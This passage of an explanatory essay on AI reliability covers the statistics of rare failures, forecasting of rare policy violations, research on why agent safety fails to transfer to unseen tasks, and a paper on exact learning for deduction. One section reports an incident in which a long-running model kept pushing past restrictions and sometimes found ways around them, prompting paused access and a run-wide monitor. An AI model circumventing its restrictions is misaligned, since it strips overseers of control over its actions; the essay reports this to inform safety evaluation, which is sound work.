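Which agent is better depends on whether there is a reliable way to recognise a correct result. With one, such as a proof checker, the erratic agent solves 99.9997% of tasks within eight attempts, while the consistent agent stays at 80%. Without one, the consistent agent is easier to use, because people can learn which tasks not to give it.

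### Failures too rare to appear in a test

If a policy completes n test runs without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most about 3/n. This limit is 1% after 300 runs and 0.3% after 1,000, but a rate of 0.3% still means about 3,000 failures in a million runs. Certifying a rate below one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure, and a single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

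Rare failures matter when they cost far more than ordinary ones. Suppose an ordinary failure costs a company $10 and the deletion of a database costs $1 million. If one run in 100,000 deletes a database, deletions add $10 to the average cost per run, as much as an ordinary failure in every run would. A test of 1,000 runs would have a 99% chance of containing no deletions.

Developers of widely used models have enough traffic to look for failures this rare. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, had the new model regenerate the last reply, and labelled the results automatically. It forecast that graders would find about 8.6 violations of its harassment policy in every 100,000 turns. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 turns would have a 92% chance of containing none. When OpenAI tested the method on the previous model, the forecast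 rates typically differed from those in that model's actual traffic by a factor of 1.2, and by more for some of the rarest categories.

The forecast covers single replies in conversations that another model helped to shape, so it can miss situations that only the new model's own earlier choices would produce. Testing an imitator on the states its expert visited has the same limitation.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an example of this problem. OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model trained to work autonomously for very long periods, and the model showed unwanted behaviour that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures,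 trained the model further and added a monitor that reviews the whole run. It then restored limited access.

Rare failures are more likely in long runs. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an unwanted action, about 0.5% of 50-step runs contain one, compared with 39% of 5,000-step runs. A bound from short test runs does not apply to long ones, because run length is part of the distribution the test samples from. Checking each action separately can also miss the problem, since OpenAI found that individually acceptable steps could lead to an outcome nobody would have approved.

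When OpenAI replayed some of the situations that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be of low severity. This is good evidence about the failures OpenAI had already seen, but weaker evidence about new kinds of failure, because the replayed cases came from the incidents that had guided the repairs. By the time of the disclosure, several weeks after access resumed, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

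### Safety on unseen tasks

An agent may learn to carry out new tasks without learning to carry them out safely. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue that this is partly inherent in safety, not just a defect of training, because safe behaviour depends on the task in a more complicated way than behaviour that only completes it. They train agents to imitate a teacher on some tasks, then compare the agents with that teacher on other tasks. The "unsafe" teacher only carries out the task, while the "safe" teacher also avoids forbidden situations or copes with disturbances.

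The theory measures the complexity of the function from tasks to the right behaviour by its Lipschitz constant, L, which is the most the right behaviour can change per unit of change in the task. If the nearest training task is a distance r from a new one, the right behaviour for the two may differ by up to L × r. When L doubles, r must halve to keep this limit the same. If tasks can vary in 10 independent ways, halving r takes about 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many training tasks.

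Slutzky and colleagues calculate L for linear-quadratic control, a standard problem in engineering. The state is a list of numbers, such as a machine's deviations from its targets, and changes at each step according to

next state = A × state + B × action + D × disturbance

where A, B and D are fixed matrices. A matrix Q sets the price of deviations and another matrix, R, sets the price of effort. The task is Q, and everything else stays the same. In both cases, the best policy multiplies the state by a matrix that depends on Q. The unsafe policy, K_unsafe(Q), minimises the expected cost under random disturbances, and the safe one, K_safe(Q), minimises the cost under the worst possible disturbances of limited total size. The learner is assumed to match its teacher perfectly on every training task, so any remaining error comes from the step to new tasks.

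The main theorem compares the two Lipschitz constants:

L_safe ≥ L_unsafe × α³ / [ ‖A‖ × (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖) ]

Here ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a list of numbers, and α, which is at most 1, measures how closely the directions where A and B are largest match those where effort is penalised least. The proof bounds L_unsafe from above, then bounds L_safe from below using tasks that split into separate one-dimensional problems. The factor on the right can be arbitrarily large if ‖A‖ is small, but it can also be below 1, and then the theorem does not show that safety is harder.

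We can work out a one-dimensional case by hand. Let A be 0.2, let B, D and R be 1, and let the task be a single price q between 0 and 1. The action is −k times the deviation.

- Without safety, the best k rises gradually from 0 to about 0.10 as q goes from 0 to 1. Its steepest slope is about 0.21.
- With safety, the worst disturbance is at first a steady push in one direction, which makes the cost proportional to (q + k²)/(0.8 + k)². The best k is therefore q/0.8, with a slope of 1.25, until it reaches 0.2. There the action cancels the old deviation completely, and k stays at 0.2 for all higher prices.

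L_safe is thus six times L_unsafe. The theorem's factor is only 0.83, so it fails to separate two cases that differ. The example also shows a weakness in using L to measure difficulty. The safe policy is the same for every q above 0.16, which makes it very easy to learn, but its Lipschitz constant is high entirely because of the tasks with q below 0.16.

Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether safety is harder to transfer in practice. The table gives the average difference between each agent's actions and its teacher's. These differences can be compared only within a setting.

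| Setting | Teacher | Training tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-quadratic, unlimited data | Safe | 0 | 1,265.5 |
| | Unsafe | 0 | 14.2 |
| Linear-quadratic, limited data | Safe | 2.2 | 4,018.1 |
| | Unsafe | 1.4 | 33.8 |
| Quadcopter | Safe (avoids banned regions) | 0.61 | 144.7 |
| | Safe (withstands disturbances) | 0.71 | 194.2 |
| | Unsafe | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
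| | Unsafe | 15.8 | 16.9 |

In the quadcopter experiment, a small neural network controls the four rotors of a simulated drone, and each task is a target position. One safe teacher avoids a fixed set of cubes in the air, and the other is trained against the worst force a limited disturbance can exert. Both were much harder to imitate on unseen targets than the unsafe teacher. With the cubes, this is probably because a small change in the target can switch the best route from one side of an obstacle to the other.

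In the customer-records experiment, the student is Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with 1 billion parameters, which performs tasks such as creating accounts and contacts in a simulated web browser. The teacher is GPT-5.2, prompted either with or without safety requirements, such as notifying the user before saving personal information or warning about an invalid email address. One student learned from each version of the teacher, and the two had similar errors on training tasks. On unseen tasks, the error rose by 9.5 for the student whose teacher had safety requirements and by 1.2 for the other.

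This difference may also arise because the safe teacher could read the safety requirements, while the student received only the task, the browser pages and the earlier commands. The student had to infer the rules from examples, and might have done better with them in its prompt. The error measures disagreement with the teacher, not harm, so rewording a warning can count as an error just as omitting it can.

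Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. They study only imitation, so their results may not carry over to agents that learn from their own interactions. The theory covers only linear-quadratic control with disturbances. It does not cover forbidden regions, and it treats the penalty on effort as fixed. It assumes unlimited data on the training tasks, a state that fades quickly without intervention, and matrices that are symmetric and commute (their order in a product does not matter). It also relies on earlier work to link the Lipschitz constant to generalisation, and its bound does not always separate the safe case from the unsafe one. In simulations with four-dimensional states, L_safe was consistently larger than L_unsafe even when the assumptions about the matrices failed.

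Slutzky and colleagues conclude that more training on a limited set of tasks may not be enough. Their experiments more clearly support the narrower conclusion that developers should test safety separately on unseen tasks, because neither an agent's success rate on those tasks nor its safety record on familiar ones shows how safely it completes them.

### Average and exact correctness

In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) go further and question whether an average is the right goal for reasoning at all.

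1. Deduction leaves no room for error, because one wrong step can invalidate the conclusion. For a well-posed problem, there is also no dispute about which answers are correct.
2. Developers of a general-purpose system do not know what problems users will bring, so they need good performance under every possible distribution. One possible distribution consists of a single problem repeated for ever, so the system has to be right on every problem.
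3. Statistical learning controls only the average loss on distributions close to the one that supplied the data. A very low average is compatible with an error that occurs every time on certain inputs.
4. Researchers who want reliable deduction should therefore aim for exact learning, which means correct answers on all well-formed inputs.

György and colleagues support the third point with a simple example. A learner receives labelled pairs of m-bit numbers and has to work out whether the labelling rule is "the left number is greater than the right" or "greater than or equal to". The two rules differ only when the numbers are equal, which happens with probability 2⁻ᵐ for random pairs. For 32-bit numbers, a learner that picks the wrong rule errs about once in 4.3 billion random pairs, so its average accuracy is almost perfect, yet it is wrong on every pair of equal numbers. With fewer than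 about 2.1 billion random examples, any learner has at least a 25% chance of picking the wrong rule under at least one of the two rules.

A learner biased towards "greater than or equal to" could still succeed if that were the true rule. György and colleagues show that many standard learners have no such bias. Swapping the two numbers and flipping every label turns "greater than or equal to" into "greater than", so a learner that treats both labels and all input positions alike cannot favour either rule. This result covers simple neural networks trained from scratch on random pairs. Its implications are less clear for a language model already trained on millions of pages about numbers, since symbols are not interchangeable in either the model or that text.

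The example also assumes that the training data is sampled at random rather than chosen. One pair of equal numbers would show which of the two rules is correct. More generally, one standard learner can exactly identify any rule that compares a weighted sum of d bits with a threshold from at most 2d + 2 well-chosen examples, or 130 for two 32-bit numbers. This suggests that deliberately chosen examples can identify a rule when random sampling cannot. However, the examples have to suit both the rule and the learner, and György and colleagues expect that a neural network would do poorly with so few.

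One objection to this argument is that existing methods keep improving. György and colleagues cite failures by older models, such as GPT-4's success rate of 0.6% on travel-planning problems, and accept that newer models often no longer show the failures people report. The long-running model in OpenAI's incident had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, so training without any guarantee of exactness can produce long and correct arguments. György and colleagues answer that even unlikely mistakes become unacceptable once a system has enough power to cause a catastrophe. Their answer is about reliability, so one correct proof does not refute it. But it applies only where errors are both very harmful and hard to catch, which is not true of most deductions.

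Another objection is that nobody could confirm that a network is exact. Testing it on every pair of 32-bit numbers would take about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ runs. György and colleagues suggest using formal verification and searching for counterexamples. They also argue that a goal can guide the design of learning methods even when nobody can fully check whether the methods meet it.

In their own experiment, ordinary training came close to exact learning. They trained a small model on logic problems with reasoning traces that apply one rule at a time. It correctly answered all the test problems from its training distribution and 99.9% of those from another. Other researchers had earlier found that a model trained without traces failed to generalise between the same two distributions. An accuracy of 99.9% would be excellent by the standard of a statistical guarantee, but it falls short of exact learning,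 which allows no errors.

Developers could also leave the deduction to a proof checker, but a model would still have to translate each problem correctly. György and colleagues cite a system that correctly translated 76% of problems of familiar kinds and 46% of others. The first premise is also weakest here, because ordinary requests are often ambiguous. When a user asks an agent to "clean up the old files", no rule of inference determines which files are old.
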